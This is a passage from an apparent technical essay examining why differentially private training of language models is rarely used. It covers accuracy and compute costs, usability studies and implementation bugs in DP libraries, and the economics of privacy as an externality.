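To train a billion-weight model optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. Under published scaling laws for ordinary training, two billion examples would suit a model of 20 billion weights. The billion-person figure is a projection, since McKenna and colleagues did not train a model that large. If it is even roughly right, only a handful of companies have enough users to train even a billion-weight language model on their own customers'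 data, which is consistent with those companies having most of today's deployments.

The same paper also contains the best evidence that DP training is losing less accuracy and needing less computing than it used to. Many earlier experiments with DP copied their settings from ordinary training. With 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people, a 335-million-weight BERT did very badly at most epsilons when its batch size was about 1,300, which is close to what the scaling laws for ordinary training recommend. Well-chosen settings matched the quality of the baselines with between a fifth and a hundredth of the computing. The VaultGemma team refined these laws and used them to plan its run. The final error was within 1% of the prediction. Until then, the largest DP-trained models had hundreds of millions of weights.

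### How far behind VaultGemma is

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation of a scene) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
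| TriviaQA (answer trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

HellaSwag offers four choices, so guessing scores 25%. VaultGemma scores 14 points above guessing, and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above it. The gap between the two models is widest on trivia questions, which require particular facts, and narrowest on questions about social situations.

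The team concluded from the comparison with GPT-2 that private training now gives models about as useful as ordinary ones from "roughly five years ago". This lag is in quality on a few tests. It doesn't mean that DP will catch up in five years, or that a company could reach 2019's results at 2019's prices, since VaultGemma trained on far more data than GPT-2. The match is also inexact, as GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag and behind on trivia.

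The comparison with Gemma 3 also reflects differences other than DP. Gemma 3 used a different mixture of training data, and VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. Nobody has trained a version of VaultGemma on the same data with the same settings and no noise, so an unknown part of the 22-point gap on HellaSwag comes from these other differences.

However, VaultGemma's guarantee is lenient, and a stricter one would probably have widened the gap. Its epsilon of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The sampling could put the same document into the data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee, so the limit for that document could be seven times higher. Protecting everything that one person ever wrote would have taken more noise.

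Part of the gap is also deliberate. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of the model that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it, and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence. No better algorithm can remove this part of the loss, because DP protects the data by keeping the model from learning such facts. This is also why Google's tests could detect no memorised training text in the model. DP does allow the model to learn facts that appear in many sequences, so if it fails to learn those, the cause is inefficiency. Trivia questions mostly concern things that many web pages mention, so inefficiency probably accounts for a good share of the 28-point gap on TriviaQA.

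### The study of privacy and hallucination

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns fewer facts makes things up, rather than writing less or being vague. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights whose training data are public and stop in 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on new data. Of the articles, 231 were science articles and 124 were articles about AI that Wikipedia's editors had written since the cutoff. The rest were filler, because DP needs large batches. They trained one version without DP, one at epsilon 16 and one at epsilon 8.

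The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the article. A separate language model split the text into individual claims and checked each against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims that were supported. "Base" in the table is GPT-J before fine-tuning.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Articles GPT-J had already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
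| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned, epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

The drops of 2.5 to 6 points erased most or all of what fine-tuning had added to the base model's score. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points, while DP fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 at epsilon 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at epsilon 8. On the science articles, DP kept a bit more than a third of the gain. When asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, the ordinary fine-tuned model at least wrote that it was a model, while both DP versions described a video game.

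Some of these differences are uncertain. On both sets of new articles, the drops at epsilon 8 were statistically significant whichever way Ramesh and colleagues tested them. At epsilon 16 on the AI articles, the drop was significant when they counted every generated text separately (p = 0.009) but not when they compared the worst text on each topic (p = 0.079). Counting texts separately overstates certainty because texts about the same topic tend to share errors. Ramesh and colleagues also say that the dip below the base model at epsilon 8 may be chance. On articles that GPT-J had seen in its original training, the differences were negligible, so the noise did not damage what the model had already learned.

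The size of the gap also depends on which model checks the claims. With a different checker, the science scores were 48.6 without DP and 46.9 at epsilon 8 when the models wrote cautiously, but 44.4 and 44.5 at the setting that allowed the most random wording. Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 AI topics by hand. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the epsilon-16 model's. The students agreed well with each other but only moderately with the automatic scorer. I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

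The researchers ran the same test on models trained with DP from the start. VaultGemma scored 43.2 on the AI articles and 39.5 on the science articles, while Gemma 3 scored 51.9 and 50.4. VaultGemma scored significantly lower than every ordinary Gemma model they tried. On the science articles, it did not differ significantly from GPT-2, which scored 39.1 (p = 0.75), even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2 predates them.

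A likely explanation is that noise flattens the model's predictions. At each word, the DP models spread their probability over more candidates than the ordinary model did. On familiar topics, the ranking of the candidates mostly stayed the same, so the answers did too. On new topics, the ranking shifted and wrong words gained probability.

Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, can hide this loss of factual accuracy. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In this study the DP models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but got more facts wrong. A company that checked only perplexity could conclude that DP had not made its model worse.

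In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the small version of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without DP, the model could learn a fact that appeared once per pass through the data. At epsilon 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times over the whole run, and at epsilon 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. But the dataset had only five facts at each frequency, about 580 lines in all, and DP performs worst on tiny datasets. The experiment shows how large the penalty can get, but it is weak evidence of how often a fact would have to appear in a corpus of billions of lines.

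### Fine-tuning an existing model costs less

Most organisations adapt an existing language model rather than train one from scratch, and this is much easier to do privately. Methods such as LoRA freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Fine-tuning all 6 billion weights of a model like GPT-J with a batch of 4,096 and a noise multiplier of 1 gives a noise ratio of about 19, while training an add-on of a million weights gives about 0.24. The original model has also already learned grammar and a great deal about the world, so it has far less to learn from the private data. The privacy guarantee covers only that data, not the web text used to train the original model.

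Recent results vary widely. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned several models with LoRA. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, used an older and smaller model, RoBERTa-base. Sha and colleagues used OPT-350M and a larger version of RoBERTa. The tasks are SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative; SST-5, giving them one of five grades; and MNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about 50%, 20% and 33% of the time, respectively.

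| Study | Model and task | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, MNLI | 87.2 | 78.9 (ε = 3), 79.2 (ε = 5), 79.6 (ε = 8) |
| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, MNLI | 79.5 | 46.2 (ε = 3), 47.2 (ε = 5), 48.3 (ε = 8) |
| Zheng and colleagues | RoBERTa-base with adapters, SST-2 | 95.1 | 86.2 (ε = 1), 89.1 (ε = 4) |
| Zheng and colleagues | RoBERTa-base with adapters, MNLI | 87.8 | 72.4 (ε = 1), 75.7 (ε = 4) |
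| Sha and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large, SST-2 | not given | 94.2 (ε = 1), 94.2 (ε = 5), 94.4 (ε = 10) |
| Sha and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large, MNLI | not given | 77.0 (ε = 1), 79.7 (ε = 5), 80.3 (ε = 10) |
| Sha and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large, SST-5 | not given | 48.3 (ε = 1), 51.4 (ε = 5), 51.6 (ε = 10) |
| Sha and colleagues | OPT-350M, MNLI | not given | 40.2 (ε = 1), 54.4 (ε = 5), 59.0 (ε = 10) |

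Gemma loses about eight points, and Llama falls most of the way to chance. For both models, changing epsilon between 3 and 8 makes little difference, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the settings. Noor and colleagues kept everything but the DP the same, including a batch size of 64, so that the runs were comparable. This isolates the effect of DP fairly, but it is a poor test of how well DP can do. With the same noise multiplier, a batch of 4,096 would have had a sixty-fourth of the noise. Zheng and colleagues used a batch of 32, and Sha and colleagues used a batch of 64 with only 1,024 training records. Judging by the scaling laws, all three studies ran DP in conditions that suit it badly, and their figures for standard methods probably overstate the necessary loss.

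The best figures, from Zheng and colleagues, appear to depend on a step that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Their method finds the few directions in which the weights move most during fine-tuning, then adds noise only in those. They report 93.2% on SST-2 and 86.8% on MNLI at epsilon 4, within two points of training without DP, but they appear to have found the directions from the private data without noise. When they added noise to both stages, MNLI accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely above guessing. When they took the directions from a different, public dataset of reviews, which is legitimate, they got 90.1% on SST-2. That is about five points below ordinary fine-tuning, and a more believable estimate of the accuracy lost.

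Sometimes DP even seems to help. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with DP improved perplexity on general text from about 180 to about 120. However, the model trained without DP had nearly memorised its data and become worse at everything else. DP's noise prevented that, but stopping the training earlier would have too. When Kunwar and Gupta fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron, perplexity rose from 17.5 without DP to 29.3 under a strict privacy setting (epsilon 0.5). Training an add-on with far fewer weights reduced this only to 27.5, so the benefit of training fewer weights is limited.

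### When the loss is small and when it is large

A good pretrained model can make up for the extra noise that comes with its size. At epsilon 5, the method of Sha and colleagues reached 59.8% accuracy on MNLI with a small version of RoBERTa, 72.0% with the base version and 79.7% with the large one. The larger models did better even when the researchers added noise to every weight, which meant more noise for larger models.

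DP reduces accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. Tightening epsilon from 10 to 1 lowered RoBERTa-Large's accuracy by 0.2 points when classifying reviews as positive or negative, and by 3.3 points when rating them from one to five. OPT-350M, a weaker model, lost almost 19 points on MNLI. Choosing between two answers relies on broad patterns shared by thousands of examples, which DP preserves well. Training on data from many people helps for the same reason, as with Gboard in Brazil.

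Private training reduces accuracy most on rare facts and small groups. In a batch of 4,000 examples, a pattern that half of them share can contribute up to 2,000 clipped gradients to the sum. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in any single direction is about as large as one clipped gradient, so the pattern stands out. A pattern that only four examples share contributes at most four clipped gradients, and much less if those gradients point only partly the same way. This happens to people who speak a minority dialect or have a rare disease. Clipping adds to the problem because examples that the model handles badly tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. The model is therefore slowest to correct its errors for the people it already serves worst.

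Ramesh and colleagues cite studies, going back to 2019, that found such unequal losses in classifiers and language models, as well as methods designed to even them out. Unequal losses are a serious objection for a hospital, because a two-point drop in average accuracy may hide a much larger drop for patients with an uncommon condition. A better average on the next model wouldn't show whether accuracy for those patients had improved.

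Lost accuracy and extra computing are therefore a good explanation for the lack of DP in training large general-purpose models, and a decent one for tasks that depend on detailed facts from a small dataset. They are a weak explanation for the many companies that only need to sort messages or predict clicks, because those companies could start from a good public model and would probably lose at most a few points of accuracy.

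### What would show that the gap is closing

The most useful evidence would be two models with the same data, design and computing, one trained with DP and one without. Ramesh and colleagues could not find a matching model without DP for VaultGemma, and most laboratories outside the large companies cannot train a model like VaultGemma with DP. Until someone publishes a matched pair, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to privacy.

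The lag in years is a rougher measure but easier to follow. VaultGemma came out in 2025 and roughly matched a model from 2019, a lag of six years. If the best DP model of 2027 matches an ordinary model from 2021, the lag will be unchanged, and private training will have improved exactly as fast as ordinary training. The 2027 model would have to match one from 2023 or later to justify saying that the gap is closing. Scores on factual questions and results for small groups should count for more than perplexity in this comparison.

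A convincing fine-tuning experiment would add noise at every stage that uses private data, train with batches of thousands of examples, and protect each person rather than each text. If accuracy on a task as hard as MNLI fell by only one or two points under those conditions, with epsilon near 1, most of the case against differential privacy for ordinary business uses would disappear.

Cheaper chips would be a weaker sign than they seem, because they make larger batches more affordable, and larger batches help only until the scaling laws flatten out. After that, a developer with a fixed number of users has to find a better algorithm or accept a larger epsilon.

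## Second explanation: they are too hard to use correctly

Researchers in usable security, who study how people handle security tools, argue that many organisations couldn't apply privacy protection safely even if they wanted to. This could explain why a company that only sorts messages or predicts clicks trains its models without protection, which lost accuracy and extra computing can't explain.

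The best-known study in that field is *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), in which Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0. The program's mathematics was sound and its interface was good by ordinary standards, but only a third of the participants succeeded, and three accidentally emailed the secret message unencrypted. Professional programmers have similar trouble. In 2017, Yasemin Acar and colleagues asked 256 Python developers to write short programs with cryptographic libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. About a fifth of the programs that worked were insecure even though their developers believed they were secure.

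Differential privacy is even harder to check than encryption. A developer can at least see that an encrypted message is unreadable, but a DP program returns a plausible number whether or not it added enough noise. Mahankali and Hallett (2026), in *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, add that cryptography offers a short list of well-understood settings, such as key lengths, while the right epsilon depends on the data and how they are used.

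### Working without seeing the data

Data analysts usually begin by looking for problems in the data, such as missing values and impossible ages, and what they find determines what they calculate. DP interferes with this habit because every look at the data should count against the privacy budget. In *Don't Look at the Data!*, Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023) watched 19 people who were new to DP (nine researchers and ten data archive staff) use DP Creator, a point-and-click tool for releasing statistics. Some of the team had helped design the tool, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

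The participants understood the privacy budget (epsilon) quickly but had more trouble with the range of each variable, such as 0 to 110 for age. The software needs this range because the noise must hide the most extreme value a person could have. Users have to set it from general knowledge, since the true minimum and maximum are themselves facts about particular people. One analyst who had worked with similar data for a month still couldn't tell whether a key variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, guessed too high, and got an unreadable histogram. Another participant gave income a wide range to hide it better. A wider range adds noise, but it doesn't strengthen the privacy guarantee, which depends only on epsilon.

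Several participants were also afraid of exposing someone by mistake. One thought that researchers without training would avoid the tool in case an error harmed their careers. This is direct evidence that difficulty can stop people from using DP, though it comes from a few people describing what they would do.

Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned*, found the same reliance on raw data in companies that had never used DP. They interviewed 19 people who analyse data and five who control access to it, at nine companies in the EU and the US. Only two of the 24 knew anything about DP, so the researchers explained it first. The analysts wanted to see whole datasets so that they could clean them, look up individual values and find corrupted records that were making a model worse. One described being paid to have an opinion and therefore "not allowed to be wrong". On average, the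 analysts wanted results that were about 98% accurate, and nobody would accept less than 95%.

Garrido and colleagues were still optimistic. Analysts at the large companies typically waited one to two weeks for access to a dataset, and noisy statistics could help them decide whether a dataset was worth applying for. Garrido and colleagues concluded that closing the gap between theory and practice was mainly an engineering problem "within striking distance", although they thought the tools for DP machine learning were too immature for widespread use. Because their participants had only heard a description of DP, the interviews show which habits it would disrupt but not how often people would use it incorrectly.

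Organisations that have deployed DP usually had an expert to prevent mistakes. In *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy* (2024), Panavas, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the US who had worked on real deployments, nine in industry, seven in government and two in non-profits. They divide a deployment into five stages: introducing the idea to everyone involved, understanding the data, adding the noise, checking the result and releasing it. Projects often go back a stage, for example when the data's users find the noisy version inadequate. Free libraries exist for adding the noise, but Panavas and colleagues still consider an expert crucial, because a faulty implementation can damage an organisation's reputation or cause legal trouble. They interviewed only people whose organisations had found such experts, so we can't tell from their study how many others gave up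 for lack of one.

### What happened when people tried the libraries

*Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative hands-on test. The 24 participants were all in the US and could program and analyse data. Half were experts in differential privacy (DP) and half were novices. Each used one of four Python libraries, six people per library. After a short handout and a tutorial, they had an hour for three tasks on invented data about restaurant visits: counting the visits on each weekday, adding up the time visitors spent there, and calculating the average time, all within a total epsilon of 1.2. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it satisfied DP and was about as accurate as their own solution.

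| Library | What participants finished | Whether finished answers were correct | Satisfaction (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivLib | All three tasks, by everyone | All wrong on the second and third tasks | 63.9 |
| Tumult Analytics | At least the first task, by everyone | All correct | 57.6 |
| PipelineDP | At least the first task, by everyone | Mostly correct | 54.5 |
| OpenDP | Nobody finished the second or third task | All correct | 38.2 |

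Participants liked DiffPrivLib best, but it was also the library with which everyone made a privacy error. All six of its users, including three experts, misjudged how much one visitor could affect the total, and the software didn't warn them. If a program assumes that each visitor adds at most 60 minutes to a total, but one visitor comes five times for an hour each, noise meant to hide 60 minutes has to hide 300. That visitor's real epsilon is then five times the stated one.

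OpenDP users got stuck 79 times, against 31 for DiffPrivLib users, and usually stayed stuck. Some of OpenDP's error messages referred to Rust, a programming language that its Python users didn't know. But a user who finishes with the wrong noise may publish a result that exposes people's data, which can't happen if the user gives up. An organisation that judges a library by how quickly its staff finish could easily choose the more dangerous one.

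With six people per library, the exact rates mean little, and Ngong and colleagues avoided statistical tests for that reason. Still, six identical failures out of six are unlikely to be due to chance. Small samples are normal in this area. In *SoK*, Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies of how people use and understand DP and found that none of those testing software had more than 30 participants.

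*I inherently just trust that it works* (2024) helps to explain why users don't catch such errors. Song, Sarathy and colleagues interviewed five developers of DP libraries and then watched 17 analysts use OpenDP or DiffPrivLib. Neither library did much to correct users' misunderstandings, especially those of people with little DP experience. Participants' trust in the libraries depended partly on clear documentation, ease of use and the institutions behind them. These are reasonable grounds for trusting a library's developers, but they don't show whether a user has called the right function with the right numbers.

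In a much larger study, Mahankali and Hallett sorted 2,021 problem reports filed on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2020 and 2025 for five DP libraries. The largest category, 31.5% of reports, was incorrect use of a library's functions. Requests for example code made up 16.7%, and general questions about usage 14.1%. Only four reports concerned installation, a common complaint about cryptographic libraries.

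The headline figure mostly reflects PySyft, a general-purpose framework for working with private data, which accounts for two thirds of the reports. In the other four libraries, incorrect use makes up only 100 of 634 reports (16%), fewer than either usage questions or requests for examples. Some reports filed under incorrect use also look like faults in the library, such as a sum that fails on large datasets because the number becomes too big to store. People report only the problems they notice, so the kind of error that DiffPrivLib's users made would rarely appear.

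### Adding DP-SGD to an ordinary training program

These tests all concern statistics, and their results may not carry over to training models. Ngong and colleagues deliberately left out machine-learning tools. Training is easier to get right in one respect, since DP-SGD clips every example's gradient and the developer doesn't have to guess how large it could be. A badly chosen clipping limit makes the model worse but leaves the guarantee intact. DiffPrivLib's users did not have this protection. But training also has many more places where something can go wrong.

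An ordinary training program shuffles the data, cuts them into batches of equal size, averages the error over each batch and computes one gradient from that average. DP-SGD changes almost every part of this, starting with the batches. The usual accounting relies on random sampling, which an ordinary shuffle doesn't provide. With random sampling, the earlier run with groups of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps has an epsilon of 1.26. If the program instead goes through the data in a fixed order that the observer knows, each example enters exactly 100 known steps, and epsilon rises to about 13. Reshuffling the data before every pass helps, but it is hard to prove by how much.

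A worse mistake is to clip gradients with the command usually built into training software, which clips only the average of the batch. In the earlier case with groups of 600 and noise of 4/600 on each weight, a single example with an enormous gradient could then shift the average by about 1 instead of 1/600. That shift is about 150 times the noise, so a single step could reveal whether the example was in the batch.

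The developer would see no error message. The privacy accountant calculates epsilon from the sampling rate, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and delta, without using the gradients, so it reports 1.26 for both the correct program and the broken one. Testing the model doesn't expose the mistake either, because the broken program loses less of the signal and will probably produce a more accurate model. A developer trying to improve accuracy could easily keep the mistake, thinking it was an improvement.

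Some networks break the guarantee even when the clipping is done correctly. Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, rescales each example using averages over its batch. One person's scan then changes the gradients of the other scans in the batch, so clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that person's influence.

Other errors happen outside the training steps. If a team builds the model's vocabulary from private text, a surname that only one customer typed can end up in the model's files without any noise. Trial runs use the private data too. Ten runs with different settings, each with an epsilon of 1.26, have a total epsilon of 12.6 by simple addition. Better proofs give a smaller total, but a team that reports only the epsilon of its final run understates the privacy loss.

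Long runs also stop and restart from saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, which must include the accountant's running total. If the total restarts from zero halfway through the 10,000 steps, the final report will give an epsilon of about 0.9 instead of 1.26. A restart can also reuse random numbers. If it repeats a step with the same noise but a different batch, anyone who has both results can cancel the noise by subtracting one from the other.

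Researchers know this kind of error well enough to test for it. *DPrivBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about DP, includes a category of algorithms that look standard but have one altered step that breaks the guarantee.

### Errors inside the libraries

A team can avoid many of these mistakes by using an existing library, but the experts who write libraries make mistakes too. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees. They stopped at the first fault in each implementation they checked, so there may be more.

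Their method detects errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. They run a program on a small dataset and save every noisy result. Then they add or remove one record and run the program again, but force each noisy step to return the same result as before. Since the program receives identical noisy results, everything it does outside those steps should also be identical. If anything there differs, private data have leaked into a part of the program that has no noise. The numbers that go into the noisy steps may differ, but only by as much as the noise is meant to hide.

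A toy example from the paper shows the second check. A program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise sized for a change of 1. Adding one person to a dataset of three raises the doubled count by 2, from 6 to 8, so the real epsilon is twice the declared one. A reader could easily miss this in a long program, because the count and the noise are each correct and only the combination is wrong. Cebere and colleagues argue that most violations similarly come from mistakes in the code that connects sound noise functions. The test is quick enough for developers to run each time they change the code.

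Even the standard description of DP-SGD can lead to mistakes. Each step ends by dividing the noisy sum by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual privacy analysis covers the sum but ignores the division. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless, because a calculation that doesn't use the private data can't weaken a DP guarantee. But some programs calculate the divisor from the data, so adding one person changes it slightly, and the usual analysis doesn't account for that change.

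This leaks information because, if training uses all the records at every step, adding one record to a dataset of 1,000 makes the divisor larger and the noise about 0.1% smaller. Nobody could detect that from one weight, but with a million weights, an observer who knows everyone else's data can measure the spread of the noise to within about 0.07%. That is precise enough to give a clue, after a single step, about whether the extra record was included. The clue gets stronger as the model grows and weaker as the dataset grows.

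Under the usual analysis, an observer who correctly identifies half of the people in the data must wrongly identify more than 40% of the people who aren't in it. Wang and colleagues found cases where that error rate falls below 20%. They also tested four published training methods, and each leaked more than the usual analysis allows. Three relied on Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP training. Opacus version 0.13 divided the summed gradients by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. A team that updated Opacus could therefore have altered its privacy guarantee without changing its own code.

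The practical danger is uncertain. Testing takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues used small datasets, where the effect is strongest, and they assumed an attacker who knows far more than a real one would. An earlier bug report on Opacus suggested that the effect hardly matters for large datasets, but Wang and colleagues dispute this. Still, these flaws remained for years in a widely used library, so an ordinary company has little chance of finding them itself.

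### Choosing epsilon and what it protects

No library can determine which epsilon is acceptable for a team. When Ngong and colleagues asked participants how strong the protection in their tasks had been, one expert thought a total epsilon of 1.2 was perhaps somewhat strong, a novice called it very strong, and another expert would have wanted about 0.5 or less.

To help users, DP Creator links epsilon to the sensitivity of the data. For information that could cause material harm if it leaked, it suggests an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. Its designers consider these values reasonable but acknowledge that experts have no agreed way to choose them. One of their non-specialist participants would have accepted the defaults. Dibia and colleagues also cite earlier work on the lack of clear guidance for interpreting epsilon and delta.

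Inside organisations, the people who make this choice often understand it least. One practitioner in the study by Panavas and colleagues said that "policy people are the least equipped to actually make decisions", although the decisions are theirs. Another, a manager in industry, described comparing line graphs of data quality and privacy to get a rough sense of where to set the limits. Organisations have reason to involve managers, since someone has to weigh a less accurate product against a risk to customers, but a manager can't do this properly without knowing how little an epsilon of 8 guarantees.

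Mahankali and Hallett found only 19 reports, or 0.9%, about setting epsilon and similar values. They warn against taking this as evidence that the choice is easy. People use GitHub to report specific software faults and tend to take general questions elsewhere, and interview studies find that the choice is difficult.

The register of past deployments in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* might help by letting teams look up the values others chose. But all 16 people who tried it had experience making or evaluating real deployments, so it's unclear from the study whether newcomers would copy suitable values or just convenient ones.

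The privacy unit is easier to get wrong than epsilon, because a team may not notice that it has chosen one. Software for DP-SGD normally protects one training example. If a hospital has 20 scans from each patient, the software computes epsilon for a single scan, because it has no information about which scans come from the same patient. To protect patients, the developer has to group the scans by patient and clip each patient's combined gradient, which usually means more noise and a worse model.

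### The tools built to make training easier

Opacus does much of this work for models written in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks. The developer passes it the model, the data and the program that updates the weights, and gets back versions that sample at random, clip each example's gradient and add the noise. It keeps a running total of epsilon and can also calculate the noise needed for a target epsilon. It gives an error message if the model uses batch normalisation, one of the mistakes above that would otherwise go unnoticed.

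Google's JAX-Privacy provides similar components for programs written in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing. It also includes tools for checking how much a model leaks. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, released DPTrainer in August 2026. Its developers say that the hard part of DP training was always the engineering. Garrido and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier.

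These tools remove the most technical errors if developers keep the defaults. A developer can still replace the random sampling with an ordinary shuffle because it runs faster, or forget to save the accountant's total. The tools also can't detect a vocabulary that the team built beforehand or trial runs that it never counted. Stricter software could prevent more of these errors by allowing only approved operations, as Tumult Analytics and OpenDP do for statistics. However, Cebere and colleagues note that organisations often have to rewrite large parts of their existing systems to use it.

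There is much stronger evidence that people make mistakes with DP than that difficulty keeps organisations from using it. Most staff at the companies that Garrido and colleagues studied had never heard of DP, and the companies had not made failed attempts to use it. Protected training is concentrated in a few very large companies, which fits the idea that it takes rare expertise, but those companies also have the most users, and DP training needs many users for reasons unrelated to expertise. The difficulty explanation is most convincing for organisations that have sensitive data and a suitable task but no specialist, such as a hospital or a medium-sized software company.

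Nobody seems to have tested such organisations directly. A useful experiment would give ordinary machine-learning developers a working training program and one of these libraries, ask them to protect each customer at a stated epsilon, and measure the epsilon they achieved. Until someone does this, any figure for how often developers make mistakes in private model training will be a guess based on tests of counts and averages.

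## Third explanation: companies gain little from using them

Companies can hire specialists in differential privacy (DP) and rent computing power, and they routinely do both when they expect to recover the cost. With protective training, they often have no reason to expect that. The company that trains a model decides whether to protect it and pays for the protection, but if the model leaks personal data, most of the harm falls on the people whose data it was trained on. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A standard example is a factory that pollutes a river. The factory would pay for a filter, but the towns downstream would get the cleaner water.

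If this explanation is right, better algorithms and easier software will help only a little, because a company could have both and still decide that privacy protection isn't worth adopting.

### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented figures, that privacy-preserving training would cost a firm $3 million a year, counting engineers, computing and lost accuracy. Without it, leaks would cost the firm's users $5 million a year through fraud, embarrassment and wasted time. The firm would have to compensate them for $1 million of that, and the users would bear the other $4 million. Assume for simplicity that the training would prevent every leak.

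If protecting a model costs a firm $3 million and prevents $5 million of harm, only $1 million of which would have fallen on the firm, then the firm and its users together gain $2 million, but the firm alone loses $2 million. Managers who look only at the firm's own accounts will leave the model unprotected, even if they understand differential privacy and employ people who can apply it.

Larger fines or access to new data could change their minds. The table gives the yearly effect of buying protection, in millions of dollars.

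| Situation | Firm pays | Firm saves or earns | Result for the firm | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 | 1 | −2 | +2 |
| Leaks also bring expected fines of 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Protection also lets the firm use data worth 4 | 3 | 5 | +2 | +6 |
| The firm faces fines of 2.5 for using data without permission | 3 | 1 | −2 | +2 |

Any expected fine above $2 million a year would be enough, but a firm will multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators caught the firm in only one year out of ten, they would have to fine it $25 million each time to reach the $2.5 million in the table. The fine must also depend on the leak. A fine for using data without permission gives a firm no reason to add noise, because the firm pays the same amount whether or not it does.

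Access to data is a reason to buy protection only if the firm can't use the data without it. If the firm could get the same $4 million by adding a paragraph to its terms of service, protection would add nothing, and buying it would lose money again.

Protection is also more likely to pay off for larger firms, because some of its cost, such as engineers' salaries, hardly grows with the number of users. If the firm has 10 million users, its $1 million share of the harm comes to 10 cents per user. At that rate, if the whole $3 million cost of protection were fixed, protection would start to pay off at 30 million users. This may be part of the reason a few very large companies do most of the protected training, though noise also does less damage when a model learns from more people.

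The firm is sometimes right not to buy protection. If leaks cost users only $2 million in total, protection would cost $1 million more than it saved, no matter who paid for it. The economic argument therefore holds only if leaks harm users substantially but cost the firm little, and researchers disagree about how much models leak.

### Privacy work inside AI companies

Most of the evidence that companies reason this way comes from interviews. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, talked to 35 people who build consumer AI products at 25 companies. They looked at whether these people knew about privacy threats, wanted to act on them, and were able to.

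The most common motive for privacy work was legal compliance, which 19 of the 35 people mentioned. Nine gave business reasons, such as standing out from competitors or calming worried clients, and five spoke of personal responsibility. One engineer said the team did privacy work only because someone enforced it. A designer who argued for doing more than the minimum met resistance from colleagues because the product already complied with the rules. In practice, companies like these do no more than the law requires.

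People gave more reasons against privacy work than for it. Nineteen mentioned the extra engineering, nine put features and user experience first, and seven worried that the model would get worse. Another seven said privacy work conflicted with their careers. According to one technical lead, people who do it properly finish less of everything else, so they get promoted more slowly than their peers. The externality from the example therefore also exists inside the company, because users benefit from the protection while the employee's career slows.

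Participants worried mostly about insecure data storage (14 people) and information that could identify someone (10). None discussed attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model, one of the main threats that DP addresses. Many participants had taken their company's privacy training, but they often found it too general to help with AI products. There was some interest in better methods. A researcher who worked on tools for building models wanted examples of how to train on users' data in a distributed way, which is roughly what federated learning (FL) does.

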